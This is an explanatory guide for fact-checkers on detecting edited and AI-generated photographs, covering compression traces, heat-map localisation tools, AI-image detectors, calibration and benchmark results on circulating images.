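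Phones have weakened the evidence that links a photograph to a particular camera. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) reports that phones' image processing adds patterns that many phones share, which can cause false matches. Loison and colleagues tested 1,200 photographs from 30 recent phones. Examiners have traditionally counted a score above 60 as a match, but on Google's Pixel 10 Pro the threshold had to rise to 2,652 to keep false matches to 5%. For iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running one version of Apple's software, the usual scoring method matched only 11.2% of photographs to the correct phone at the same false-match rate. Subtracting the average score for the other phones raised this to 93.8%.

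The individual pattern apparently survives, but the new score works only if the true camera is among the candidates. Loison and colleagues do not consider it ready for casework. They matched whole pictures to phones and did not look for edits. The shared pattern probably makes edits harder to detect too, because a piece pasted in from another phone of the same model would carry part of the pattern the examiner expects.

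### Pixels that their neighbours predict

Because a camera estimates two thirds of its colour values, many pixels are predictable from those around them. Suppose every second cell in a row measures red, and the readings are 10, 20 and 40. The simplest method fills the gaps with averages, giving 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, so every second value lies exactly halfway between its neighbours. Real cameras use more elaborate rules, but these also leave a regular pattern, and software can map where it breaks. A piece pasted from another camera model's photograph may follow a different rule, and even a piece moved within the same photograph can be out of line with the surrounding pattern.

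Resizing leaves a similar repeating pattern, called a resampling pattern. If a forger doubles the size of a figure before pasting it in, the editing program fills the gaps between the old pixels in much the same way, so the figure has a regularity that its surroundings lack. Rotating the figure also leaves a trace.

Both tests need a file that nobody has resized since the edit. Platforms resample the whole image when they shrink it, so a resampling pattern across the whole image is no reason for suspicion.

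### Copied regions

In 2008 Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a photograph of four missiles taking off. According to *The Hydra Problem* (van Ess, 2026), the original showed three, and somebody had cloned the fourth using smoke from the others. Newspapers around the world put the altered photograph on their front pages before bloggers noticed the cloning.

Software finds such clones by searching a picture for matching areas. Some programs compare only distinctive points, such as corners, which is fast. Others compare the surroundings of every pixel, which is slower but more accurate. Good programs find a copy even after the forger has rotated or resized it. The search needs only the picture, and because it compares visible content, compression affects it less than most other tests.

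Copy detection software also flags areas that naturally look alike, such as the windows of an office block, so a person has to check every match. The software usually marks both areas without showing which is the copy, though Verdoliva describes newer programs that look for resampling patterns to tell them apart. Copy detection is little use when an AI tool fills a gap with newly generated smoke, because the picture then contains no matching area to find.

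### Two rounds of compression

A forged JPEG has often been compressed twice, once in the camera and once after the edit. Each time, the software rounds the strength of every 8×8-pixel pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. Suppose the step size for one pattern is 5 in the first save and 3 in the second.

| Strength after the first save | Divided by 3 | Number in the second file |
|---|---|---|
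| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 25 | 8.33 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

The numbers 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur in the twice-saved picture, whereas a picture that has gone through only the second save contains all of them. A chart of how often each number appears in the twice-saved picture therefore has gaps, or empty bins, at two of every five positions.

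If the forger pastes in a face from elsewhere before the second save, the face's strengths are generally not multiples of 5, so they fill the gaps. This is usually true even if the face comes from a JPEG with the same step, because its old blocks line up with those of the photograph in only one of 64 possible positions. If the face's strengths are spread evenly, each has a 40% chance of landing in a gap, and the chance that ten of them from one block all miss is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

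Lin et al. (2009) used this effect to calculate how likely each block of a picture is to have been altered, producing an early heat map. Real files are messier than the table. Most strengths are near zero, and the program rounds the pixels to whole numbers between saves, which puts a few stray values into the gaps.

The trace left by saving a JPEG twice depends on the rounding steps used in each save. If the first step is 3 and the second is 5, every value still appears, but some occur twice as often as others. A much coarser second save removes nearly all of this unevenness. Resizing does more damage, because the new pixels no longer line up with the old blocks. In Verdoliva's examples, saving again at quality 90 or shrinking to 90% was enough to make JPEG-based tests fail badly, and platforms often do both. It is ordinary for a whole image to have been saved twice, since a photographer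 who crops a picture saves it again.

A related test, JPEG ghosts, saves the picture again at every quality setting and subtracts each result from the picture. Strengths that are already close to multiples of 5 barely change when the software rounds them to multiples of 5 again. An area once saved at a particular quality therefore shows up as a dark patch at that setting, if its blocks still line up.

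### Error level analysis

Error level analysis resaves the image at a fixed quality, subtracts the result from the original and brightens the difference until it is visible. Krawetz (2007) included it in a white paper for a computer-security conference, and free websites have made it popular. The reasoning is that the values in a JPEG change less with each save, so a newly added area should change more than the rest and look brighter.

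Unedited photographs also have bright areas. A strength of 0 stays 0 whatever the step, so a clear sky, where nearly all strengths are 0, hardly changes. A strength of 40 becomes 39 when the step is 3. A brick wall has dozens of such strengths in every block, and each one adds to the difference, so the wall looks brighter than the sky. Hair, lettering and the outlines of people also look bright, and someone checking for a forgery will look at them first.

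The *Tutorial* on FotoForensics, a free site that offers the method, accordingly tells users to compare edges with edges and surfaces with similar surfaces. This is sound advice, but users must still judge by eye how bright an edge should be. A FotoForensics *Tutorial* on common mistakes adds that the method does not identify the cause of a difference. Verdoliva writes that the method relies on noise intensity alone, which can easily mislead.

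A press photograph shows what can go wrong. In February 2013 Paul Hansen won the World Press Photo award for a picture of mourners carrying two Palestinian children to their funeral. That May, PetaPixel's *Forensics Analyst Claims That the World Press Photo Winner is a Composite* (2013) reported Krawetz's conclusion that Hansen had combined several pictures. Krawetz concluded this partly because the people in the middle were much brighter under error level analysis.

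World Press Photo appointed Farid and another specialist, Kevin Connor, who examined Hansen's raw file, the unprocessed data from the camera (The Week's *World Press Photo of the Year was not a fake*). Farid found that someone had lightened some areas and darkened others, but he ruled out a composite (Dartmouth's *World Press Photo Denies Winner Was a Fake (The Telegraph)* (2013)). In an interview, *'Fake' World Press Photo isn't fake*, he said that error level analysis produces an indecipherable image instead of an answer and mislabels both altered and original pictures. A newsroom therefore loses little by leaving this test out. By the time of the interview, the accusation had 17,000 shares on Facebook and World Press Photo's clarification had 130 (1854 Photography's *World Press Photo controversy*).

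### Heat maps from trained software

Most current tools learn from examples instead of relying on one trace. Developers give a neural network thousands of altered pictures, each with a mask that marks the altered pixels, and adjust the network until its output resembles the masks. For a new picture, the network gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the tool shows the scores as colours, often red for high and blue for low. Researchers call this task of finding the altered pixels localisation.

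*TruFor* (2022) became a standard point of comparison. It extracts a learned fingerprint that brings out traces of the camera and of later processing, then maps the places where those traces are inconsistent. A second map shows where the first may be giving a false alarm. TruFor can't recognise a wholly generated image, probably because such an image has no genuine part to compare with the rest.

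To score a heat map, researchers usually count every pixel above 0.5 as flagged and calculate a number called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly flagged + missed)

Suppose an edit covers 10,000 pixels and a tool flags 12,000, of which 8,000 are right. The tool has wrongly flagged 4,000 pixels and missed 2,000, so its F1 score is (2 × 8,000) / (2 × 8,000 + 4,000 + 2,000), or 0.73. A perfect map scores 1. Average F1 scores often cover only altered pictures, as in *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) and *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so a tool could flag part of every genuine photograph without lowering its score.

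Dou and colleagues made 115,013 altered pictures to find out why such tools fail. When they trained a tool on one kind of edit and tested it on another, it missed most of the altered pixels but flagged few untouched ones. A blank map is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Existing tools had more trouble detecting removals and AI edits than pasted and copied areas.

The pictures used to train the software mattered as much as its design. TruFor's design scored 0.32 on a collection of AI edits after training on older forgeries, and 0.92 after training on GIFTBench. On another collection, NIST16, the same change in training halved its score, from 0.32 to 0.16. The best of the existing designs averaged 0.60 across twelve outside collections, with scores ranging from 0.20 to 0.92. A fact-checker rarely knows which of these collections a suspect picture resembles.

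### When the AI tool rebuilds the whole picture

An AI editing tool can either paste the new area back into the original file, which Mareen and colleagues call splicing, or return the whole picture as its model rebuilt it, which removes the boundary between old and new traces. To compare the two, Mareen and colleagues altered 3,124 photographs in many ways with six AI models and ran existing localisation tools on a test portion of the results. The table gives the average F1 of the three tools that did best on spliced edits.

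| Tool | New area pasted back | Whole picture rebuilt | Rebuilt, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | not tested |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

The scores in the last column may not hold for other generators, because the extra training used pictures from the same generators as the test. When the researchers trained MMFusion only on edits made with the FLUX models, it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on other FLUX edits but 0.10 on objects inserted by an older model, Stable Diffusion 2. This matters to a newsroom because it can't control which software a forger uses. The test also left out chatbots that edit a picture from a written request without a marked area. If those return a rebuilt picture, their edits belong with the harder cases.

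Training on altered objects also biased the tools toward flagging objects, even unedited ones. In one test picture, the AI had changed a random rectangle that included a sign in the background. The retrained TruFor missed the rectangle and flagged an unedited tennis racket. Adding random rectangles to the training pictures reduced this bias.

Newer methods target AI edits directly. *DinoLizer* (2025) beat TruFor and four other tools on every collection its developers tried except TGIF2's predecessor, where TruFor was slightly ahead. Its F1 score stayed steady as JPEG quality fell from 100 to 40. But the compression test used CocoGlide, which Mareen and colleagues describe as 512 small spliced pictures, so it doesn't show how well the tool works on compressed copies of rebuilt pictures.

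### Copies that platforms have saved again

Laboratory compression is milder than a real upload. *CBDiff* (2025) tested four tools on forgeries from three older collections of conventional edits, after the images had passed through Facebook, Weibo, WeChat and WhatsApp. After Facebook, TruFor averaged an F1 of 0.57 and CAT-Net 0.50, while the paper's new method, CBDiff, reached 0.67. After WeChat, CAT-Net averaged 0.22. On one collection, CAT-Net scored 0.63 after Facebook and 0.14 after WeChat, so a tool's map of the same forgery can change greatly depending on which platform the copy came through.

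Small edits are the hardest to detect. Van Ess, who makes a detection tool, gives the example of a 50×50-pixel change in a 4000×3000 photograph, or 0.02% of the picture. A score for the whole image averages such a change away, which is a good reason to use localisation. But if Facebook then shrinks the picture to 720×540, the altered area measures 9×9 pixels, barely more than one JPEG block. An edit that size can still change a word on a protest banner, but it leaves too few pixels for most of these tests to work with.

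### What a coloured region can mean

A coloured region marks pixels that the software scored as unlike the rest, which can happen for many innocent reasons. A publisher may have added a logo or blurred a child's face. A photographer may have brightened the foreground, as Hansen did. A phone in portrait mode blurs the background automatically, and Apple's version also adds an artificial noise pattern. In a short survey that Nikoukhah quotes, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP called such tools interesting but difficult to use, and asked for fewer false positives and more explanation.

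The checker can avoid some of these errors by deciding which area matters before opening the map. If the dispute is about a flag in someone's hand, the question is whether the flag differs from similar parts of the same picture. For tests based on noise, Verdoliva recommends choosing the area first and comparing it with the rest of the picture. Running the tool on other photographs from the same source also helps. If it flags faces in every picture from an agency, the result reflects the agency's processing and is not evidence about the disputed face.

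Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when they rely on different traces, because two maps that both depend on JPEG compression can make the same mistake. A shape on the map that follows the outline of a suspicious object is a good lead, but the original photograph is far better evidence, as in the 20 edits that Yu and colleagues linked to their originals. Without an original, the map can justify a closer look and more questions to the person who posted the picture, but it isn't enough on its own to support an accusation.

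### AI enhancement

All these tests depend on part of the picture being unchanged since it was taken. AI enhancement recalculates every pixel, so the tests can no longer usefully show where someone altered the picture. A heat map of an enhanced picture may be blank or coloured all over, and neither result shows whether the content is true.

Enhancement also erases traces of earlier editing. Mareen and colleagues enlarged their spliced fakes with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler, then shrank them back to their original size. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07, and TruFor's from 0.78 to about 0.22. Enlarging and shrinking the pictures without AI did far less damage. Someone who innocently sharpens a fake before passing it on can therefore destroy the traces that would have exposed it. Mareen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which genuine pictures set off detectors for AI images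 after a generative tool had processed them without changing their content.

AI upscalers add details that the camera didn't record. Suppose a face in a crowd measures 20×20 pixels and an upscaler makes it eight times larger in each direction. The new face has 25,600 pixels, but the camera recorded only 400. Ordinary enlargement would produce a blur, whereas an AI upscaler adds eyelashes, wrinkles and perhaps a scar that resemble those in its training pictures. Shrinking the new face and comparing it with the old one doesn't prove that these details are right, because many different faces shrink to nearly the same 400 pixels. A checker who wants to rely on the scar has to find it in the unenhanced file or in another photograph.

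Enhancing a picture can also be hard to distinguish from changing its content. Van Ess recalls an artist who in 2021 colourised portraits of prisoners at S-21, a torture centre in Cambodia, and added smiles to the faces of people whom the guards were about to execute. Because the colouring covered every part of the portraits, a map of altered pixels would have been little help, but anyone could see that the smiles were false by looking at the original photographs.

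## Run an AI-image detector and know what it measures

Tests for editing look for a part of the picture that differs from the rest, so they are of little use when a generator made the whole picture. A detector instead gives the whole picture a single score, which most tools show as a percentage or a verdict of "AI" or "real". To produce that score, a tool may look for traces left by a generator, compare the picture with stored examples or assess whether the scene is plausible. Each method fails on different pictures, so it helps to know which one a tool uses.

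### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained one on 720,000 images. Half were photographs, and half were fakes from a single generator, ProGAN, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs were the leading type of generator before diffusion models.

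They then tested the classifier on images from 11 generators and measured average precision, which shows how well the scores rank fakes above photographs (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). Blurring some training images and re-saving some as JPEGs, as websites do, greatly improved the results for most generators. On GauGAN, which the classifier had not seen in training, average precision rose from 67 to 98. Wang and colleagues suggested that the generators of the day shared some systematic flaws.

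In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested a classifier trained on GAN images against three newer generators, two of them diffusion models. It correctly accepted more than 99% of the real photographs but flagged only 3% to 5% of the fakes. GANs leave a regular, repeating pattern in an image's fine detail, and the diffusion models did not. The classifier had apparently learned to look for that pattern and to label everything else real. Ojha and colleagues call its "real" category a sink class, because anything unfamiliar ends up there.

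Even with the threshold tuned on the test answers, the detector's accuracy on latent diffusion images reached only 62% or 63%. A verdict of "real" from such a detector therefore means only that it did not find the traces it was trained to detect.

### Borrowing the features of a general vision model

Instead of training a large network on fakes, Ojha and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures to match images with captions. CLIP turns any picture into a list of 768 numbers. Their software stores these lists for a set of photographs and ProGAN fakes, then gives a new picture the label of the stored list closest to its own. A second version trains one small layer that assigns a weight to each of the 768 numbers. Both versions averaged 82% to 84% accuracy on types of generator that were not in their training data, compared with 53% to 58% for the older classifiers.

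Many later detectors build on CLIP or similar models, and their published scores can be very high. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% on the test collection that Ojha and colleagues introduced, for a detector trained only on photographs and ProGAN fakes. But that collection mostly covers old generators.

An earlier detector of this type, C2P-CLIP, scored 93.8% on the same collection. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested it on ten sets of images from later generators and social networks in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, and its balanced accuracy was 60.0%. The original detector by Ojha and colleagues averaged 62.4% on those sets. On images from the generators DALL·E 3 and FLUX it got 47% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

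### Passing the picture through an autoencoder again

Reconstruction methods rely on the last step of latent diffusion, in which a decoder makes all the pixels. Every finished image is therefore one that the decoder can produce, so encoding it and decoding it again should return it almost unchanged. A photograph usually changes more, because the process replaces it with the nearest picture the decoder can make.

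*AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) presents a detector that needs no training. It encodes and decodes a picture with an autoencoder and measures how much the picture changes. A small change suggests a generated image. Because a checker seldom knows which generator to suspect, the software tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest change.

Blurred photographs cause false alarms because they have little fine detail to lose, so, like AI-generated images, they come back from the detector's autoencoder nearly unchanged. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested AEROBLADE at a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine photographs, and it flagged 48% of those that were slightly blurred.

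Pandey's own method compares the two pictures through DINOv3, a general vision model, instead of pixel by pixel. The score is:

s = −log(1 − cos(φ(v), φ(R(v))))

- *v* is the picture, or a crop from its centre of at most 256×256 pixels.
- R is the round trip through the autoencoder, so R(*v*) is the copy that comes back.
- φ is one layer of DINOv3, which turns a picture into a list of 1,024 numbers.
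- cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.

Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the score is the negative logarithm of that distance, so a smaller distance gives a higher score. If the copy of a generated image has a similarity of 0.999 to the original and the copy of a photograph has 0.99, the scores are 6.9 and 4.6 using natural logarithms. The score has no upper limit, so it can't be a probability, and someone has to choose a threshold before it can be used to classify an image.

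The choice of layer also matters. The last layer of a vision model mostly represents what a picture shows, and the copy shows the same thing. At that layer, a generated image scored higher than a photograph only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. At layer 16, in the middle of the network, it did so 78% of the time.

### How exact the decoder has to be

The method works extremely well when the checker has the generator's own decoder. Pandey tested it on images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, taken from Synthbuster, a collection in which each generated image has a matching photograph. The table shows the share of fakes caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, with 200 images from each version. Each range covers two ways of making the photographs the same size as the fakes, shrinking and cropping.

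| Generator | With its own decoder | With a near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5–100% | 16.5–21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99–100% | 16.5–26% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 94.5–95% | 16–42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7–30.5% |

The result in the last row was partly accidental. Pandey had predicted that Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder would detect its images, but it detected only 7% of them. The developer's official files contained two versions of the autoencoder, with slightly different internal settings, and the second version detected every image. This result is weaker evidence than the others because Pandey found the right version only after the first test had failed, but it shows how specific the trace is to one version of the autoencoder.

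That is a serious limitation for anyone checking a viral picture. Adobe does not publish the design of its Firefly generator, and none of the eight autoencoders that Pandey tried caught more than 8.5% of Firefly's images when the photographs had been shrunk to match. A high score with a generator's decoder is strong evidence that the image came from that generator or passed through its autoencoder, but a low score may only mean that the tool lacks the right decoder.

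### What one upload does to the trace

Pandey also trained detectors without any generated images. Each of 5,000 photographs supplied three training pictures: the photograph itself, its autoencoder copy labelled as fake, and a blurred version labelled as real. The blurred versions train the detector not to treat softness as a sign of AI. When they were left out, one detector's false alarms on softened photographs rose from 5% to about 30%. The same detector, trained with them, caught 87.5% of the fakes in GenImage, a widely used test collection, at a 5% false-alarm rate. SimLBR, which was trained on 162,000 generated images, caught 85.3%.

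The advantage disappeared when the pictures were altered after generation. Pandey's trained detectors lost 19 to 27 percentage points when the pictures were shrunk to three-quarters of their size and re-saved as JPEGs, or mildly blurred. SimLBR, which uses DINOv3's last layer, lost at most 8. An ordinary upload can have as large an effect. Facebook shrinks a generated image 1,024 pixels wide to 720 pixels, 70% of its width, and then compresses it again. Reconstruction is therefore worth trying on a file that comes straight from its source, but is much less useful on a copy from a social network.

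Pandey's score also counts blur as evidence that a photograph is genuine, the opposite of AEROBLADE's mistake. This avoids wrongly flagging blurry photographs as fake, but it also lets a forger hide a fake by blurring it a little.

Pandey recovered some of the losses by putting the scores from the two kinds of detector on a common scale and adding them. Detection rose from 85.3% to 91.5% on GenImage and from 84.0% to 87.1% on Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. Pairing SimLBR with a second detector that uses the same DINOv3 layer did not produce a similar gain. As with heat maps, a second tool helps most when it relies on different traces.

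### Asking a multimodal model

A multimodal model, such as a chatbot that accepts images, can give a verdict on whether an image is AI-generated and a reason in words. Yu and colleagues asked eight general-purpose models for both. Some developers train specialised models on written descriptions of the flaws in AI images. On pictures that had circulated online, the general-purpose models did better on average than the specialised models or the conventional detectors.

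Their main advantage is knowledge of the world. Yu and colleagues' collection includes a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. The model Kimi K3 flagged it as fake because the sign had survived the wildfire and the letters and flames looked irregular. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Both explanations sound sensible, so someone who asked only one model would have had no reason to doubt its answer.

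The useful part of Kimi's answer is the claim about the sign, because a checker can confirm it from news reports without trusting the model. A checker can't look up "The lighting is consistent" in the same way. The written reason also may not be what produced the verdict, since the model can write a plausible explanation for a right or a wrong answer.

A correct verdict may also have little to do with the image itself. Some answers relied on the model recognizing a fake that had already circulated. Most of the general-purpose models caught fewer fakes after the researchers cropped out the surrounding post, which sometimes included a caption or watermark that gave the answer away. Someone who wants a judgement on the picture alone can crop it first and leave the story out of the question. A yes-or-no answer also gives the user no threshold to adjust, so a newsroom that wants fewer false alarms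 has to change the question or the model.

### Shortcuts in the training pictures

A network in training picks up whatever most easily separates the real images from the fakes, even if it has nothing to do with AI, which researchers call shortcut learning. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues examined six collections used to train and test detectors, including those of Wang and Ojha. In all six, the fakes were PNG files, a format that saves pictures without loss. Nearly all the photographs had been through JPEG compression. A network could therefore do well by labelling any image with JPEG damage as real.

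To test whether detectors did this, Grommelt and colleagues trained classifiers on GenImage and then saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 95, a change few people would notice. Average accuracy was 54%, and the classifiers now mistook most of the fakes for photographs. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also tested uncompressed genuine portraits, which contained no such traces. One classifier wrongly flagged nearly 20% of these portraits, but only 5% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and none at quality 60, because it had learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity.

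In a newsroom, such a detector would tend to miss a fake that had passed through a social network and to flag a photographer's genuine uncompressed file, which is the file a careful checker asks for.

Detectors can also use image size as a shortcut, because each generator in GenImage produces pictures of one size, while the photographs vary in size. When Grommelt and colleagues matched both compression and size in the training pictures, average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though matching cut the training set from 320,000 images to about 75,000.

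An even simpler cue separates real from generated images in Chameleon, which was designed as a harder and more realistic test. Pandey found that all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with only 1 of its 11,170 generated ones. A rule that labels every image of any other width AI-generated would catch 99.99% of the generated images with no false alarms, without examining their content.

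The detectors in Pandey's tests resize or crop every picture to a fixed square before analysing it, so they made little use of this giveaway. Removing it lowered their scores by 0 to 4 points. But a tool that reads a file's dimensions could score almost perfectly on Chameleon and still be useless on a picture from a reader. A company's claim of 99% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the company explains how it matched the photographs to the fakes.

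Even when the real photographs are carefully matched in size to the fakes, the matching method can change which detector does better. On Synthbuster, one of Pandey's detectors beat SimLBR by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk to the size of the fakes, but lost by 9.7 points when they were cropped instead.

### Training on matched pairs

One remedy is to make each training fake from a photograph, so that the two differ as little as possible apart from the generator's traces. Guillaro and colleagues did this for their detector, B-Free. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate 51,517 photographs with the same content, using an editing mode in which they marked no area to change. They also used it to replace objects, and in some versions they restored the original background so that the detector would learn to detect local edits too. In total, they made six fakes from each photograph.

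They then compared this with two simpler ways of making the fakes, using the same network each time. Balanced accuracy on the ten later sets was 61.9% with fakes made from written descriptions of the photographs, 80.7% with autoencoder copies, and 96.4% with the full B-Free method. The data also made a large difference to other designs. When Guillaro and colleagues retrained a CLIP-based detector on B-Free's pictures instead of ProGAN fakes, its accuracy rose from 45% to 74%.

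Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found that autoencoder copies give detectors another shortcut, even though they seem perfectly matched to the original photographs. JPEG compression has usually removed some of a photograph's finest detail, and the decoder adds similar detail back, so the copy contains more of it than the original. A detector can then learn to treat fine detail as a sign of AI. One existing detector caught 93% of such copies, but its detection rate dropped sharply when the researchers removed a little of the finest detail.

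Their method, DDA, makes each training fake in three steps. It first passes a photograph through an autoencoder. It then replaces the copy's finest detail with the photograph's own, using the same kind of pattern strengths that JPEG stores. Finally, it blends the two pictures:

x_mix = r × x_real + (1 − r) × x_syn

Here x_real is the photograph, x_syn is the corrected copy, and r is the photograph's share of the blend, chosen at random. If r is 0.2 and a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 105 in the copy, the blended value is 104. The blend is so close to the photograph that the detector has to learn from very faint traces of the decoder. Training on these fakes instead of plain copies raised balanced accuracy on GenImage from 86% to 95.5% and detection of FLUX images from 64% to 87%. Five of six older detectors without matched training caught fewer than 4% of DDA's fakes, while accepting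 at least 96% of the photographs as real.

Matched training removes false clues, but it can't train a detector to recognize the traces of a generator that works differently. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that use a completely different process. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports B-Free scores of 98.9 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 60.2 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 72.1 on GPT-Image-2.

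Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, which tested 23 versions of 16 detectors, without adjustment, on 2.6 million images. Detectors with the same design but different training data differed in performance by as much as 20% to 60%. On three recent commercial generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, average accuracy was only 18% to 30%. The date and contents of a detector's training set are therefore a better guide to its performance than its architecture, but few public tools disclose them.

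### Where the percentage comes from

A typical classifier ends by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. The total, *t*, can be any number, so the software squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

During training, the software adjusts the weights to raise the totals for fakes and lower those for photographs. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3.5 gives 0.97, which a website will show as "97% AI". If recompression weakens the traces and the same picture's total falls from 3.5 to 0.5, the website will show 62%, even though the picture's origin hasn't changed.

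A score of 97% is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 97 of every 100 pictures with that score are fake. Researchers test calibration by grouping pictures with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that are fake. If only 60 of 100 pictures that score about 97% are fake, the score is off by 37 points. Guillaro and colleagues found that the average gap across all groups was 37 points for the version of their detector trained on fakes generated from text, and 4 points for the full B-Free.

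A detector can rank pictures well and still be badly calibrated. The version with the 37-point gap scored a random fake higher than a random photograph 93.5% of the time, yet its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 61.9%. Suppose photographs score between 0.01 and 0.05 and fakes between 0.1 and 0.4. A tool with its threshold at 0.5 would call every picture real, even though a threshold of 0.07 would classify them all correctly.

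Detectors can also be extremely confident when they are wrong. Guillaro and colleagues tested another detector, NPR, on DALL·E 3 images and matching photographs. Its balanced accuracy was 0.6%, so it must have accepted almost all the fakes as real and flagged almost all the photographs. By their measure of overconfidence, its scores were often close to certainty.

A detector's good calibration on one collection of images doesn't carry over to other kinds of pictures, or to a newsroom where fakes are rarer than in the test set. Developers usually train and test on roughly equal numbers of fakes and photographs, a mixture few newsrooms receive. Unless the detector's calibration has been tested on similar pictures, a result of "97%" means only that this picture scored high on that tool's scale.

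### Setting a threshold from genuine photographs

A newsroom can make the detector's scale more useful without collecting any fakes. It runs the detector on photographs it knows are genuine and sets the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of them score above it. Pandey sets thresholds this way because a detector's operator knows what genuine photographs look like but not which generator will appear next. The calculation is the same as for the SynthID watermark, with genuine photographs in place of unmarked pictures.

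Suppose a picture desk has 99 genuine photographs and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. If four of them score at least as high as the new picture, the result is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 5%, and the desk flags the picture. If five do, the result is 6%, and the desk doesn't flag it. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score in the set, and the desk flags only pictures that score above it. For a 1% rate, the new picture has to score higher than all 99 photographs, and for a rate of one in a thousand the desk would need at least 999 photographs.

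A small set also leaves the true rate uncertain. The 5% is an average over many possible sets of 99 photographs, and the rate for any one set could easily be from about 2% to 10%. With 999 photographs, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

The genuine photographs used to set the threshold also have to resemble the picture being checked. When Pandey applied a threshold set on fresh photographs to photographs re-saved at JPEG quality 75, the false-alarm rate of the detectors trained on autoencoder copies rose from the intended 5% to between 15% and 19%. SimLBR's rate stayed between 4% and 6%. To check a picture from Facebook, the desk should therefore upload its genuine photographs to Facebook, download them again and score those copies. It should include any night scenes, portraits or heavily processed phone pictures it expects to check, and repeat the process whenever the tool's maker updates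 it.

This procedure controls only the false-alarm rate. You can't tell from genuine photographs how many fakes will score below the threshold, and that number can vary widely. In Pandey's test of Stable Diffusion XL, thresholds for the two versions of the autoencoder were set on the same 200 photographs at the same 5% false-alarm rate. One version caught every fake, and the other missed 93% of them.

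## Judge a detector by its results on images that circulate

How many fakes a detector catches depends on which fakes the testers choose. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) notes that developers report accuracies above 95%, but that accuracy drops sharply in practical settings. Newsrooms mostly see pictures posted as evidence for a claim, often after other people have cropped and compressed them, so the most relevant test for a newsroom uses such pictures.

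### A test built from disputed pictures

WildAIGC-Bench, a collection of circulating images that Yu and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closest. It holds 600 images generated, edited or enhanced by AI and 638 genuine photographs. AI models regularly search news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for the fakes, and people then check that the evidence of AI use concerns the image itself. The genuine photographs show the same kinds of subject as the fakes and have credits or archive records that support their origin.

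Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on the collection: ten detectors, six specialist multimodal models and eight general-purpose ones, such as Gemini and GPT. The general-purpose models received one picture at a time, with no links or background information, and had to choose between "real" and "fake". The table gives the average for each group.

| Type of system | Fakes flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
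|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors (10) | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Specialist multimodal models (6) | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose multimodal models (8) | 52% | 6% | 73% |

The best system was Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a balanced accuracy of 79%. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 photographs but missed 240 of the 600 fakes. Kimi K3 came next with 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. The best of the ten detectors, B-Free, flagged 36% of the fakes and 3% of the photographs.

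Balanced accuracy can make very different tools look alike. The specialist model FakeVLM scored 58% and the detector PE-518 scored 61%. FakeVLM flagged two thirds of the fakes but also half of the genuine photographs, so its flags are very weak evidence that an image is fake. PE-518 flagged only 23% of the fakes but fewer than 2% of the genuine photographs. Its flags therefore deserve attention, but it misses so many fakes that an unflagged picture is almost no more likely to be genuine.

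### How one detector fell from 95% to 61%

PE-518 is also the clearest example of a score that did not carry over. Yu and colleagues built it by training a general vision model on three existing collections of fakes and photographs. Its balanced accuracy averaged 95% on eight older test collections, the highest of the ten detectors. The fall to 61% came entirely from missed fakes. Its detection rate dropped from an average of 93% to 23%, while its false-alarm rate fell slightly.

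On the older collections, the detector scored a random fake higher than a random photograph 98.6% of the time on average. On WildAIGC-Bench it did so 56.6% of the time, little better than guessing, so no threshold, including a lower one, could have separated the two groups well.

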